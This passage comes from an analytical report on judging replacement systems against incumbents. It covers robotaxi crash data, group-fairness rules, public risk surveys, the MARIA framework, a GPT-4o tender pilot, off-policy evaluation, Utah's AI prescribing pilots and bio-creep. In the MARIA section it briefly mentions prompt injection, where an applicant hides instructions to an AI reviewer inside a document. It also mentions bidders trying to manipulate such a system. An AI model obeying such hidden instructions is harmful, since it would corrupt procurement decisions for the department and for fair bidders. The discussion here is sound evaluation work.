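Crash records show little about whether driverless cars have fewer minor crashes than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared all reported crashes in San Francisco and found 14.1 per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Waymo had driven only about a million miles there, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups may also have reported scrapes at different rates. Waymo's sensors detect contacts that a person might ignore, and in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

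Correcting for unreported property-damage crashes is much harder than correcting for unreported injuries. Waymo's website gives two estimates of the share of human drivers' property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. Using the first would mean multiplying the recorded human rate by 2.5, and using the second would mean multiplying it by 3.3.

In June 2025, Waymo changed its website to focus on the most severe crash outcomes (Waymo, 2025). These outcomes matter most and are the easiest to compare fairly, though a sceptic might suspect the company of choosing outcomes that make it look good. The figures for minor crashes are still available to download.

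There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They have had about 180, where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and studies by different researchers using different methods have all found a large reduction. The reduction is probably around 80%, though the exact figure depends on the baseline. Part of the benefit comes from avoiding other people's mistakes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

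Serious injuries are rarer, but the difference is large enough to be clear. Waymo's published rates correspond to 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, against about 58 for human drivers. Even allowing for luck, this suggests a reduction of at least 85%. However, Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and leaves a crash out if it can't get the report in time. On the other hand, it doesn't correct the human figure for unreported crashes.

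The record is still too short to compare automated and human driving on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024, but the company's cars had driven only 50 million miles by then. Human drivers on comparable streets were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.09 deaths partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of avoiding a fatal crash over 50 million miles.

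Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish deaths separately. It may reach that distance soon. At the rate IIHS found, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in none or one over the same distance, that would be fairly good evidence that they are safer, but two or three would be too many to show this.

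Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate than human drivers' plausible, since many people die because someone was drunk, speeding or distracted. But a reconstruction of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

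### Other companies

Waymo's record doesn't show that robotaxis in general are safe. In the San Francisco study, Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles during its pilot and 63.9 after it began full service, about four times Waymo's rate. Cruise had driven less than a million miles, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, so Waymo's results would have been a poor basis for approving Cruise.

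Teoh and colleagues counted 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024 for Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Ten were serious enough that someone might have called the police. They couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't have Zoox's mileage. Those 10 crashes would give Zoox a worse rate than the human average of 4.06 per million miles if it had driven 2 million miles, but a better rate than Waymo's if it had driven 10 million.

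Their data end before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, and American crash reports don't cover the Chinese fleets. Judging either would require a record of every crash above a known severity and the miles driven in each place, as Waymo provides. Miles with a safety supervisor in the car should be listed separately, because the crash rate over those miles reflects how safe the computer and the person are together.

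IIHS wants the federal government to make companies report their mileage every month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising. Until then, researchers can compare the companies' crashes only in limited ways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. The mix can show what kinds of crash a fleet is prone to, but a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

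## How much safer, and for whom

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes covers passengers, people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians together. A total like this can fall sharply while one group becomes worse off. Suppose traffic in a city injures 1,000 people a year, and replacing the human drivers with automated cars would change the numbers like this:

| People injured per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
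|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 800 | 310 | −61% |
| On foot | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| On bicycles | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |

Perhaps the automated cars leave too little room when they overtake bicycles. Total injuries would halve, but 50 more cyclists would get hurt each year.

A *total rule* looks only at the bottom row, while a *group rule* looks at every row. If H_old,g and H_new,g are the yearly harm to group g before and after the replacement, the two rules are:

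- total rule: Σ H_new,g ≤ Σ H_old,g, adding up all the groups
- group rule: H_new,g ≤ H_old,g for every group g

Any system that passes the group rule also passes the total rule, because a sum can't rise if none of its parts does. The cars in the table pass only the total rule. But the result depends on how the city defines the groups. If it counted pedestrians and cyclists together, their injuries would fall from 200 to 190, and the cars would pass both rules.

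Koopman imagines automated cars in the United States that never kill their own passengers but triple pedestrian deaths from the 7,522 recorded in 2022. Total road deaths would still fall from about 40,000 a year to about 23,000, but the benefit would go to people who can afford robotaxis, while those who can't would bear the extra risk.

That is a good reason to care about groups, but a strict group rule can lead to many more injuries overall. If the city in the table refused the cars, it would spare 50 cyclists, but 550 other people would get hurt. The best option is usually to make the company fix the overtaking, and to keep its cars off busy cycling streets until it does.

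Waymo's record doesn't show this conflict for the largest groups. The Department for Transport cites company figures of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Those figures don't show how smaller groups, such as children or people in wheelchairs, fare.

### The Gain and Guard Rule

The plan that the road-safety group published in June 2026, Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, has two conditions for full-scale commercial deployment:

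- **Gain:** the cars must have at least ten times lower rates of deaths, injuries and crashes than human drivers, on average across all the conditions in which they may operate.
- **Guard:** they must not have higher rates than human drivers in any one of those conditions.

"Never worse" applies to what engineers call operational design domains, the combinations of roads, weather and hours that a system can handle, such as freeways on dry days or city streets at night. The Guard half stops a company from offsetting dangerous driving in one domain with a very good record in another, but it doesn't directly protect groups of people.

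So a fleet could meet both conditions and still be worse for cyclists. Suppose that in each domain human drivers injure 1,000 people, 60 of them cyclists, and the automated cars injure 100, 90 of them cyclists. Total injuries fall by 90% in every domain, but injuries to cyclists rise by 50%.

The Gain half protects larger groups, as long as the amount of driving stays the same. If total harm falls to a tenth of its previous level, no group that made up at least a tenth of the victims can end up with more victims than before. Pedestrians account for nearly a fifth of American road deaths, so a tenfold cut in all deaths would rule out Koopman's example. Smaller groups, such as road workers, could still end up with more victims.

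For these groups the plan has a separate requirement, which Andrew Miller describes in Changing Lanes. Companies must show that their cars detect people equally well whatever their skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. A regulator can test this on a track before anyone gets hurt. But it would make more sense to require that the car detect each group at least as well as a careful driver would. Under the plan's requirement, a car that detected 99.9% of adults and 99.5% of children would fail, even if human drivers noticed only 98% of both and the car would be safer for everyone.

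### Is ten times the right number?

*Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, a Streetsblog op-ed setting out the group's case, argues that matching human drivers is far too low a bar. It compares this to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt at all. This isn't a good analogy, because a belt only slightly better than nothing is still worth wearing until a better one arrives. The better argument is that much safer cars already exist. The group wants the requirement to rise eventually to a hundred times safer than human drivers.

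Miller, who contributed to the plan, thinks Waymo already meets the tenfold requirement. That depends on the measure. Being ten times as safe means having 90% fewer crashes, and Waymo's results fall on both sides of that line:

| Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% | 20 |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% | 12.5 |
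| Insurance claims for property damage | 88% | 8.3 |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 82% | 5.6 |

The rule names deaths, injuries and crashes. If a company has to reduce each tenfold, Waymo doesn't yet pass, and the rule would hold back the safest fleet with a long public record.

Waymo also couldn't prove a tenfold reduction in deaths any time soon. By the rule of three, its cars would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death, which would take about 13 years at 4 million miles a week. A fleet exactly ten times as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing that. In practice, a regulator would have to judge the Gain half mostly on injuries.

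The Guard half is harder to verify because it divides the record into smaller pieces. If a fleet had Waymo's overall injury-crash rate in some domain, and human drivers had their usual rate there, about 2.5 million miles would normally be enough to show that the fleet was no worse. Waymo drives that far in less than a week. But if the domain were heavy rain at night, and that made up a thousandth of Waymo's driving, collecting 2.5 million miles in it would take 12 years.

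Each domain also needs its own human baseline. Waymo estimated that human crash rates in four counties were roughly two to six times the overall average between midnight and 4 a.m., depending partly on whether it was a weekday or a weekend. The overall average would therefore be the wrong baseline for night driving.

Miller worries that one unlucky crash in a small domain could disqualify a good fleet, or that regulators could dismiss a real problem as bad luck. Miller proposes that states agree in advance on a shared list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each. They would then judge safety in each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations instead of deaths. This would make the rule workable in the larger domains, especially if regulators set a small margin, as in a non-inferiority trial. Regulators would still need simulations and track tests for rare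 conditions.

The rule does more harm the longer it delays cars that are safer than the drivers they would replace. In the city with 400 taxi injury crashes a year, holding back a fleet that is four times as safe would mean 300 extra crashes a year, minus those its pilot programs prevent. The delay is worthwhile only if the tenfold requirement makes companies improve their cars faster. If they would improve just as fast while carrying passengers everywhere, a lower requirement would save more people.

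### Six requirements instead of one

Koopman is among the contributors named in Families for Safe Streets' *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026), the press release for the plan. Koopman's own list of conditions, described earlier, grew out of work with Widen, in which they argued that a fall in total harm is necessary but not enough. Koopman and Widen set six requirements for an automated vehicle:

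1. It is at least as safe overall as human drivers in similar cars and conditions.
2. It doesn't shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
3. It almost never drives negligently, and it copes well with other people's mistakes.
4. Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards.
5. None of its particular behaviours is unreasonably dangerous, whatever its overall crash rate.
6. Its maker deals with questions of ethics and equity, such as openness about crashes and who takes the blame for them.

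The second is a group rule. Koopman and Widen imagine that road deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt the public would accept this.

Under the third, a company can't excuse its cars' crashes by blaming other drivers. A robotaxi that keeps braking for no visible reason might get hit from behind twice as often as other cars without being legally to blame. Koopman and Widen therefore want both its at-fault crashes and its total crashes to compare well with those of human drivers.

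The fifth reflects how American recalls work. Regulators recalled Teslas for rolling through stop signs, without having to show that the cars crashed more often than others.

The sixth covers what researchers call a moral crumple zone, where the nearest person takes the blame for a machine's failure. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the test driver received supervised probation under a plea deal, while the company faced no criminal charges. Koopman and Widen also question testing prototypes in disadvantaged areas, where injured residents might receive less compensation.

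One objection is that requiring a vehicle to meet all six requirements could block a system that saves lives. If a vehicle had an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, it would have only a 53% chance of meeting them all. Koopman has replied that the thresholds require only reasonably good performance, often no better than a competent person's. Combining everything into one score instead would let a large gain for passengers outweigh a loss for pedestrians.

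This reply works well for negligent driving, since a company can fix a car that runs red lights, but less well for the fourth requirement. Koopman and Widen want companies to follow standards because a new fleet has no long safety record, and good engineering practice is some evidence that it will be safe. A regulator could reasonably refuse a newcomer that ignored those standards. But once a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers, sending its passengers back to human drivers over a missing certificate would hurt people, so a fine would be better. A fine would also be better for a company that hides details of its crashes, unless it hides so much that nobody can judge its safety.

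The second requirement deserves more weight, but it needs a margin. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report under which no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm. Taken literally, this rule would let a tiny increase in risk for one small group outweigh any benefit to everyone else. A fleet could also fail by chance. If it were exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, and a regulator tested each group separately with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, there would be a 40% chance that at least one group appeared worse off. Koopman's later version rules out only a "substantive" increase, which is more sensible.

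The sixth principle in Britain's 2026 draft says self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The Department for Transport's explanation is stricter and rules out improving overall safety at any group's expense. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate". If everyone else became safer, a 50% rise in injuries to cyclists would surely count, but a 2% rise might not.

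The British transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principle when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but can still weigh a small increase in risk for one group against a large benefit for others. This flexibility helps prevent a good system from being blocked for a trivial reason, but it also makes it easier to overlook a real harm to a small group. Publishing a margin for each major group would reduce both risks.

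### What people ask for

Surveys generally find that people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China to rate how acceptable they found different frequencies of death, such as one death per 10,000 people a year. About half rated them for human-driven cars and the rest for self-driving cars. The researchers then worked out how rare deaths from each kind of car had to be for the same share of people to accept them.

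Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries. On average, self-driving cars had to be this many times as safe:

| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The two samples gave similar results for deaths, but neither represents its country because interviewers recruited people in places such as parks and shopping malls. A follow-up found no significant difference in willingness to ride between a human-driven taxi and a self-driving one that was five times as safe. Only 120 people judged the safer taxi, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

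Taking these answers literally creates a bigger problem. Half of the Chinese respondents would accept at most about 2 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars, but the actual rate was about 188. By that standard, the government should ban human driving, which hardly anyone wants.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) analysed answers from 1,745 people in a nationally representative US survey. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason was that people thought very highly of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly also wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

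Some of this confidence may be justified. In the earlier example of impaired drivers, 5% of the driving caused more than half of the crashes, so everyone else had half the average crash rate. Switching to a car only 10% safer than average would raise their risk of crashing. But Shariff and colleagues also surveyed people on how they ranked against other drivers, which avoids this problem, and still found that people overrated themselves.

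The other reason was a dislike of automation. Shariff and colleagues asked half of their respondents about a human Uber or Lyft driver instead of a self-driving car. People were more willing to accept the human driver than the self-driving car when both were 75% or 90% safer than average, but there was no clear difference at 10% or 50%. It seems that many people would also turn down a human driver who was only slightly better than average.

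British research suggests that people demand more safety before using an automated vehicle themselves than before supporting its widespread introduction. According to DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, three in four respondents were willing to use an automated vehicle only if it was much safer than a careful and competent driver. Yet in a February 2025 survey, the share who would support widespread introduction almost doubled if the vehicles reduced deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leaving them unchanged. People may be reluctant to ride in a slightly safer car but still want it to replace more dangerous drivers.

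Discussion can also change what people ask for. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran six public workshops in three locations for the Department for Transport. The department reports that participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and that support grew once they understood that such a driver is safer than average. Participants mostly described good driving in terms of behaviour, not crash rates. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported a similar standard and 39% opposed it, although people who answer consultations aren't a random sample of the public.

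### Should a regulator do what people ask?

The best argument for following public demands is that people have to share the road with self-driving cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent share Kalra's worry that early crashes could cause a backlash. But they accept that requiring the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers could delay them and lead to many deaths. They don't intend their results for immediate use in regulation. They call acceptable risk a political matter and suggest looking for a middle ground.

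A regulator shouldn't treat the survey figures as safety limits, because the answers vary too much with the question and most respondents had probably never ridden in a driverless car. In two of the studies by Liu, Wang and Vincent, lower trust, but not stronger negative feelings, explained why people were less willing to accept the risk from self-driving cars. If trust is the reason, independent crash data might do more to change people's minds than a higher safety multiple.

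Public demands should count for more in deciding who may bear extra risk. A passenger who doubts that a robotaxi is safe enough can take another taxi, but a cyclist can't choose who is driving the car behind. A regulator should therefore ask cyclists before allowing any increase in their risk, and give their answers more weight than those of potential passengers.

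## Testing a replacement before it takes over

Police and insurers record crashes, so a city can at least estimate how often its human drivers crash. For many other jobs that AI might take over, nobody has measured how often the people now doing them make mistakes. A government department may have scored bids for contracts for decades without ever checking whether it picked the best ones.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), who work at the Australian science agency CSIRO, give four reasons in *MARIA* why the right answers may be missing:

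- Nobody can know them. A court that keeps a defendant in jail can't find out what that person would have done if released.
- They come late. A supplier's fraud may surface years after a department approved the supplier.
- They cost too much. Three experts could each spend five hours on one research paper, but not on every paper a journal receives.
- Nobody wants to collect them. An organisation could track how accurate its reviewers are, but it may prefer not to.

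Only the first of these problems cannot be solved. An organisation with one of the others should consider paying for correct answers to a few hundred cases before it relies on a less direct method.

### Comparing two systems without an answer key

MARIA is a framework for estimating the difference R_new − R_old when neither risk is known. R here is a list of risks, including poor performance, unfairness, security holes and cost. Evaluators can choose among three kinds of comparison:

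| Comparison | What evaluators do | How a bad system could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Run the same case repeatedly, reword it or reorder it, and see how much the answers change | Give every case the same score |
| Capability | Compare benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost | Copy the reviewers' mistakes |
| Interaction dominance | Make the systems compete in automatically scored games, such as trying to change each other's beliefs or predict each other's next move | Argue persuasively for wrong answers |

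Capability is the hardest of these to interpret. Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable system could also do more harm if nobody controls it, so a higher benchmark score can also mean more risk. The games suit cases where one AI system replaces another, because programs can play thousands of matches and human staff can't.

The full procedure has 15 steps in four phases:

1. Evaluators write down their assumptions, collect realistic cases, and choose a baseline and some measures.
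2. They run both systems on identical cases and look for places where the results diverge.
3. They check that the measures themselves are stable, correct for biases in them, and study the cases with the largest differences. Any games focus on these cases.
4. They put the measures on a common scale and rank the systems. One system beats another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the systems count as incomparable.

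Chen and colleagues tried the first two phases on an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person steps in. The proposal was to replace one of the two people with a large language model.

The model's scores were stable when it assessed each application ten times, but they were slightly more sensitive than people's to rewording and reordering. They agreed only moderately with human reviewers' scores, and generally less than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. There were also signs that the model's scores might favour large suppliers. Using the model saved time but exposed the process to prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the model in a document.

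Under MARIA's ranking rule, these results would make the two arrangements incomparable. That seems right, and the results also give the organisation a useful list of things to fix.

The case study also assumes that the human reviewers' risk is tolerable, and that the AI doesn't bring new kinds of risk that overwhelm the existing safeguards. An evaluator should check both assumptions, because a comparison can be trusted only if they hold. Prompt injection is a good reason to doubt the second assumption.

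### The tender case

A CSIRO team with some of the same members reported firmer numbers for a similar system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who assess bids for government contracts. The developers didn't train it on past decisions, because a model that had learned to imitate the department's reviewers would have agreed with them for the wrong reason.

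Lee and colleagues prepared 200 synthetic tenders and had both human pairs and AI–human pairs assess them. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the AI–human pairs 2.8%. The researchers conclude that the department can safely adopt the AI-based process, with continued monitoring.

The 0.2-point difference is less than half a tender out of 200, which is too small to mean much. If each tender counted as one yes-or-no result and the two kinds of pair were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3.5 to +3.1 points. The AI–human pairs could therefore be twice as inconsistent as the human–human pairs.

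Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5%. They describe it as a limit on the difference between the two arrangements' inconsistency rates, but they use it as an absolute threshold, comparing it with the AI–human pairs' whole rate of 2.8%. A 5-point margin on the difference would be far too generous, because the AI–human pairs could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass.

Synthetic tenders also reveal little about how the system would cope with real bidders, who may try to manipulate it to win a contract.

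### Agreement is not correctness

Even a large trial with a clear result would show only that an AI system and a person agree about as often as two people do. They could agree because both are right or because both have made the same mistake. If human reviewers overrate well-written bids, a model that also overrates them will agree with the reviewers, and the department will keep hiring the suppliers who write best.

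The danger is greatest when the second reviewer is there to catch what the first one misses. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI system can still make a laboratory safer by spotting hazards that people overlook. In one example, a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI system notices 70%. Multiplying their miss rates, 20% and 30%, means both miss 6% of hazards.

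That multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. With the same two accuracy rates, the result could be anywhere from 0% to 20%:

| Overlap between the misses | Person and AI agree | Both miss the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| What chance would produce | 62% | 6% |
| As large as possible | 90% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the AI misses everything the person misses, so adding it prevents nothing, yet this pair agrees most often. A laboratory that chose its AI system by its agreement with staff would pick the useless one. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous, especially when people defer to the AI uncritically, but the published table covers only uncorrelated errors.

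The best way to find shared errors is to plant cases with known answers, such as a tender with a forged certificate. An organisation can also ask experts to check a random sample of decisions on which the person and the AI agreed. Chen and colleagues would reserve scarce expert checks for high-risk disagreements, which saves money but can't reveal a mistake that both reviewers made. (They do recommend analysing cases of agreement as well, though mainly with automatic measures.)

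### What makes a human baseline trustworthy

Planted cases also make it possible to measure the people. Researchers often do this badly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 studies that compared AI models with people, and argue that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well enough documented to support claims of "superhuman" performance. They want researchers to:

- define which people the baseline is meant to represent, and recruit a suitable sample of them;
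- give people and AI the same test items, with comparable instructions and effort;
- test enough people, and report the uncertainty in the result;
- publish enough detail for others to check the comparison.

When an AI system is compared with people, the number of people tested matters as well as the number of answers they give. Suppose five doctors each look at the same 100 dangerous prescription requests and catch 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 of them, an average of 79. An AI system catches 90. Because there are only five doctors and they differ a lot, the 95% interval for the doctors' average is about 61 to 97, so the AI may be no better than the average doctor. Treating the doctors' 500 answers as independent would ignore those differences and narrow the interval to about 75 to 83, making the AI look clearly better.

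As with drivers, the choice of people to compare the AI with can matter even more. Doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than the tired doctors the AI would replace, even if they are the same people.

### Learning from the incumbent's records

When an organisation has records of the incumbent's decisions and their outcomes, it can use them to estimate how a replacement would have done, without letting the replacement decide anything.

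Suppose a clinic's staff handle requests for repeat prescriptions. For requests that look alike on paper, they renew 80% and refer 20% to a doctor, depending only on who is on duty. An AI system would renew half and refer half. The clinic has 1,000 records:

| Decision | Records | Patients harmed | Share under staff | Share under AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 800 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
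| Refer | 200 | 2 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

The staff harmed 42 of 1,000 patients, or 4.2%. The clinic estimates the AI's rate by *importance weighting*, which gives each harmed patient a weight equal to the probability that the AI would make the decision the staff made for that patient, divided by the probability that the staff would make it. Decisions the AI would make more often than the staff therefore count for more. Forty of the harmed patients have a weight of 0.625 and two have a weight of 2.5, so the AI's estimated rate is (0.625 × 40 + 2.5 × 2) / 1,000, or 3.0%.

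The method becomes unreliable when the two decision-makers differ a lot. If the staff had referred only 1% of requests, each referral would have a weight of 50, and a single harmed patient among them would raise the estimate by 5 points. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. A patient referred ten times in a row would have a weight of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500.

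It fails completely when the AI would do something the staff never did. Suppose the AI would renew 50% of requests, refer 30%, and change the dose in the remaining 20%. The staff never changed a dose, so no record shows what happens. The same calculation now gives 2.8%, which looks even safer, but only because it counts the harm from dose changes as zero. (A careful analyst would notice that the weights now average 0.8, when they should average 1.)

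Unrecorded reasons for referral can also bias the estimate. If staff refer people who sound ill on the phone and don't write this down, the referred patients will do worse than others because they were already sicker.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned importance weighting into a safety test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their algorithm uses one part of the records to search for a promising new way of making decisions, and the rest to calculate a cautious lower bound on how well it would perform. It proposes the change only if the bound reaches a minimum the user has chosen, such as the incumbent's performance. The split matters because anyone who tries enough candidates on the same records will find one that looks good by luck.

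This approach puts the burden of proof on the replacement, as a non-inferiority trial does. The researchers tested the algorithm on two simple simulated tasks and on real marketing data. Its strictest version needs many records, while the versions that need fewer give only approximate guarantees.

Later methods use the records more efficiently. Jiang and Li (2016) combined the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which makes the estimate vary less if the model is good. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) showed how to weight the situations a decision-maker reaches instead of whole sequences of decisions, which avoids multiplying together the weights for each decision.

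*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) probably has the most sensible approach to actions with few or no records. The new system copies the incumbent where records are thin and departs from it only where they are plentiful. In the clinic, the AI could refer more patients but couldn't change doses. This is safe, but a really new idea has to be tested some other way.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

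An organisation can also try the replacement on live cases. In *shadow running*, people do the job as before while the new system processes the same cases. Nobody acts on its answers, so the test puts nobody at extra risk. But if the AI would have refused a prescription that a doctor granted, nobody learns what would have happened to the patient without it. The system eventually has to start making decisions, and the organisation can limit the danger by handing over in stages.

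In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot runs under a state programme that temporarily waives rules for companies testing AI. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

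An earlier pilot, by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of about 190 medicines. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they do. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The system can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

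In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, and officials point out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was worried about what would happen once the doctors stepped back. The important question is how much the early stages can reveal about the later ones.

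Suppose the reviewing doctors recognise every mistake and find none. By the rule of three, the clean record would show this much:

| Patients reviewed | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a fault that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

The first 100 patients can reveal a system that often goes wrong, but not one that goes wrong occasionally. A test that small is reasonable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little damage, but less so for Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats as well as vitamin D. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 renewals of a blood thinner go badly wrong, doctors would have to review 30,000 without finding a serious mistake.

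Later sampling catches persistent faults, but slowly. If doctors check a random 5–10% of renewals, an average of 10 to 20 patients will have received a faulty renewal by the time a doctor sees one. The samples should therefore be larger for more dangerous drugs.

### What the doctors' agreement shows

The pilots mostly judge the AI by how often doctors agree with it. A third company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements. A system that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing it, so the stricter second stage is a useful backup.

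Doctronic has said that its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time. But if doctors refuse 3% of renewals, a program that approved every request would also score 97%, and it would miss every dangerous one. Utah sensibly requires the company to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately.

The rate also depends on what the doctors compare. In a study of 500 online urgent-care visits that Doctronic cited in its application, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the AI better in 36.1% of them, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong.

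In the first stage, the doctors review a decision the AI has already made, which may make them more likely to agree. It would be better for some of them to decide before seeing the AI's answer. A second doctor could judge the same requests to show how often two doctors agree, which is needed to tell whether 97% is good.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state figures, obtained by journalists, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if the company had followed up all 600 patients, finding no harm would still be consistent with a harm rate of 0.5%. But the agreement requires it to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who has a stroke months later may not think to tell the company. The 600 may also have been the easiest cases, since the AI has to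 refer the difficult ones elsewhere.

None of this shows that the AI is worse than what it replaces. Doctronic's application says that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, while its AI asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines every time. Most Utah counties are short of primary-care doctors, so some patients would run out of tablets without it. To find out whether patients are better off, the state could offer AI renewal to some of them at random, then compare missed doses and hospital admissions in the two groups over a year.

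## How small losses add up over successive replacements

A trial or pilot judges one replacement at a time. But a company may update an AI system every month, and each new version is judged against the one before it. If every version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of acceptable replacements can end with a system that nobody would have accepted at the start. This danger, called *bio-creep*, also exists in drug trials.

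### Ten small steps down

Suppose a hospital uses a program that reads scans and gets 80% of cases right. The program's maker offers a cheaper version that is truly 2 percentage points worse, and the hospital runs a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 5 points. With 10,000 cases per group, the 95% confidence interval for the loss would typically run from 0.9 to 3.1 points, so the new version passes. The hospital installs it, and the next version is again 2 points worse than the one it replaces.

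| Round | Success rate before | Success rate after | Total loss since the start | Chance of passing the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 99.9% |
| 5 | 72% | 70% | 10 points | 99.7% |
| 10 | 62% | 60% | 20 points | 99.2% |

There is a 96% chance that all ten versions pass. If they do, the program's error rate will have doubled from 20% to 40%, even though each trial correctly showed that the new version was less than 5 points worse than the one before.

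In general, if each replacement is d points worse than its predecessor, the success rate after k rounds is

S_k = S_0 − k × d

The margin limits the loss at each replacement (d) but not the number of replacements (k). A trial comparing the tenth version with the original would reveal the accumulated loss, even with only 100 cases per group.

This decline depends on the maker offering a slightly worse version every time. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of drug trials and found that this kind of decline, called bio-creep, was rare except when the existing drug's effect had changed between trials, which violates the constancy assumption.

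Better candidates are more likely to pass a non-inferiority trial. Suppose the incumbent has an 80% success rate, and half of a company's candidates are 3 percentage points better and half are 3 points worse. In a trial with 1,000 cases per group and a margin of 5 points, the better candidates would pass almost every time and the worse ones about 19% of the time. About five in six approved versions would then be improvements, so the success rate would tend to rise.

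Bio-creep is therefore a bigger worry when a company has a reason to offer slightly worse versions, for example because they are cheaper to run.

### Keeping the lucky candidates

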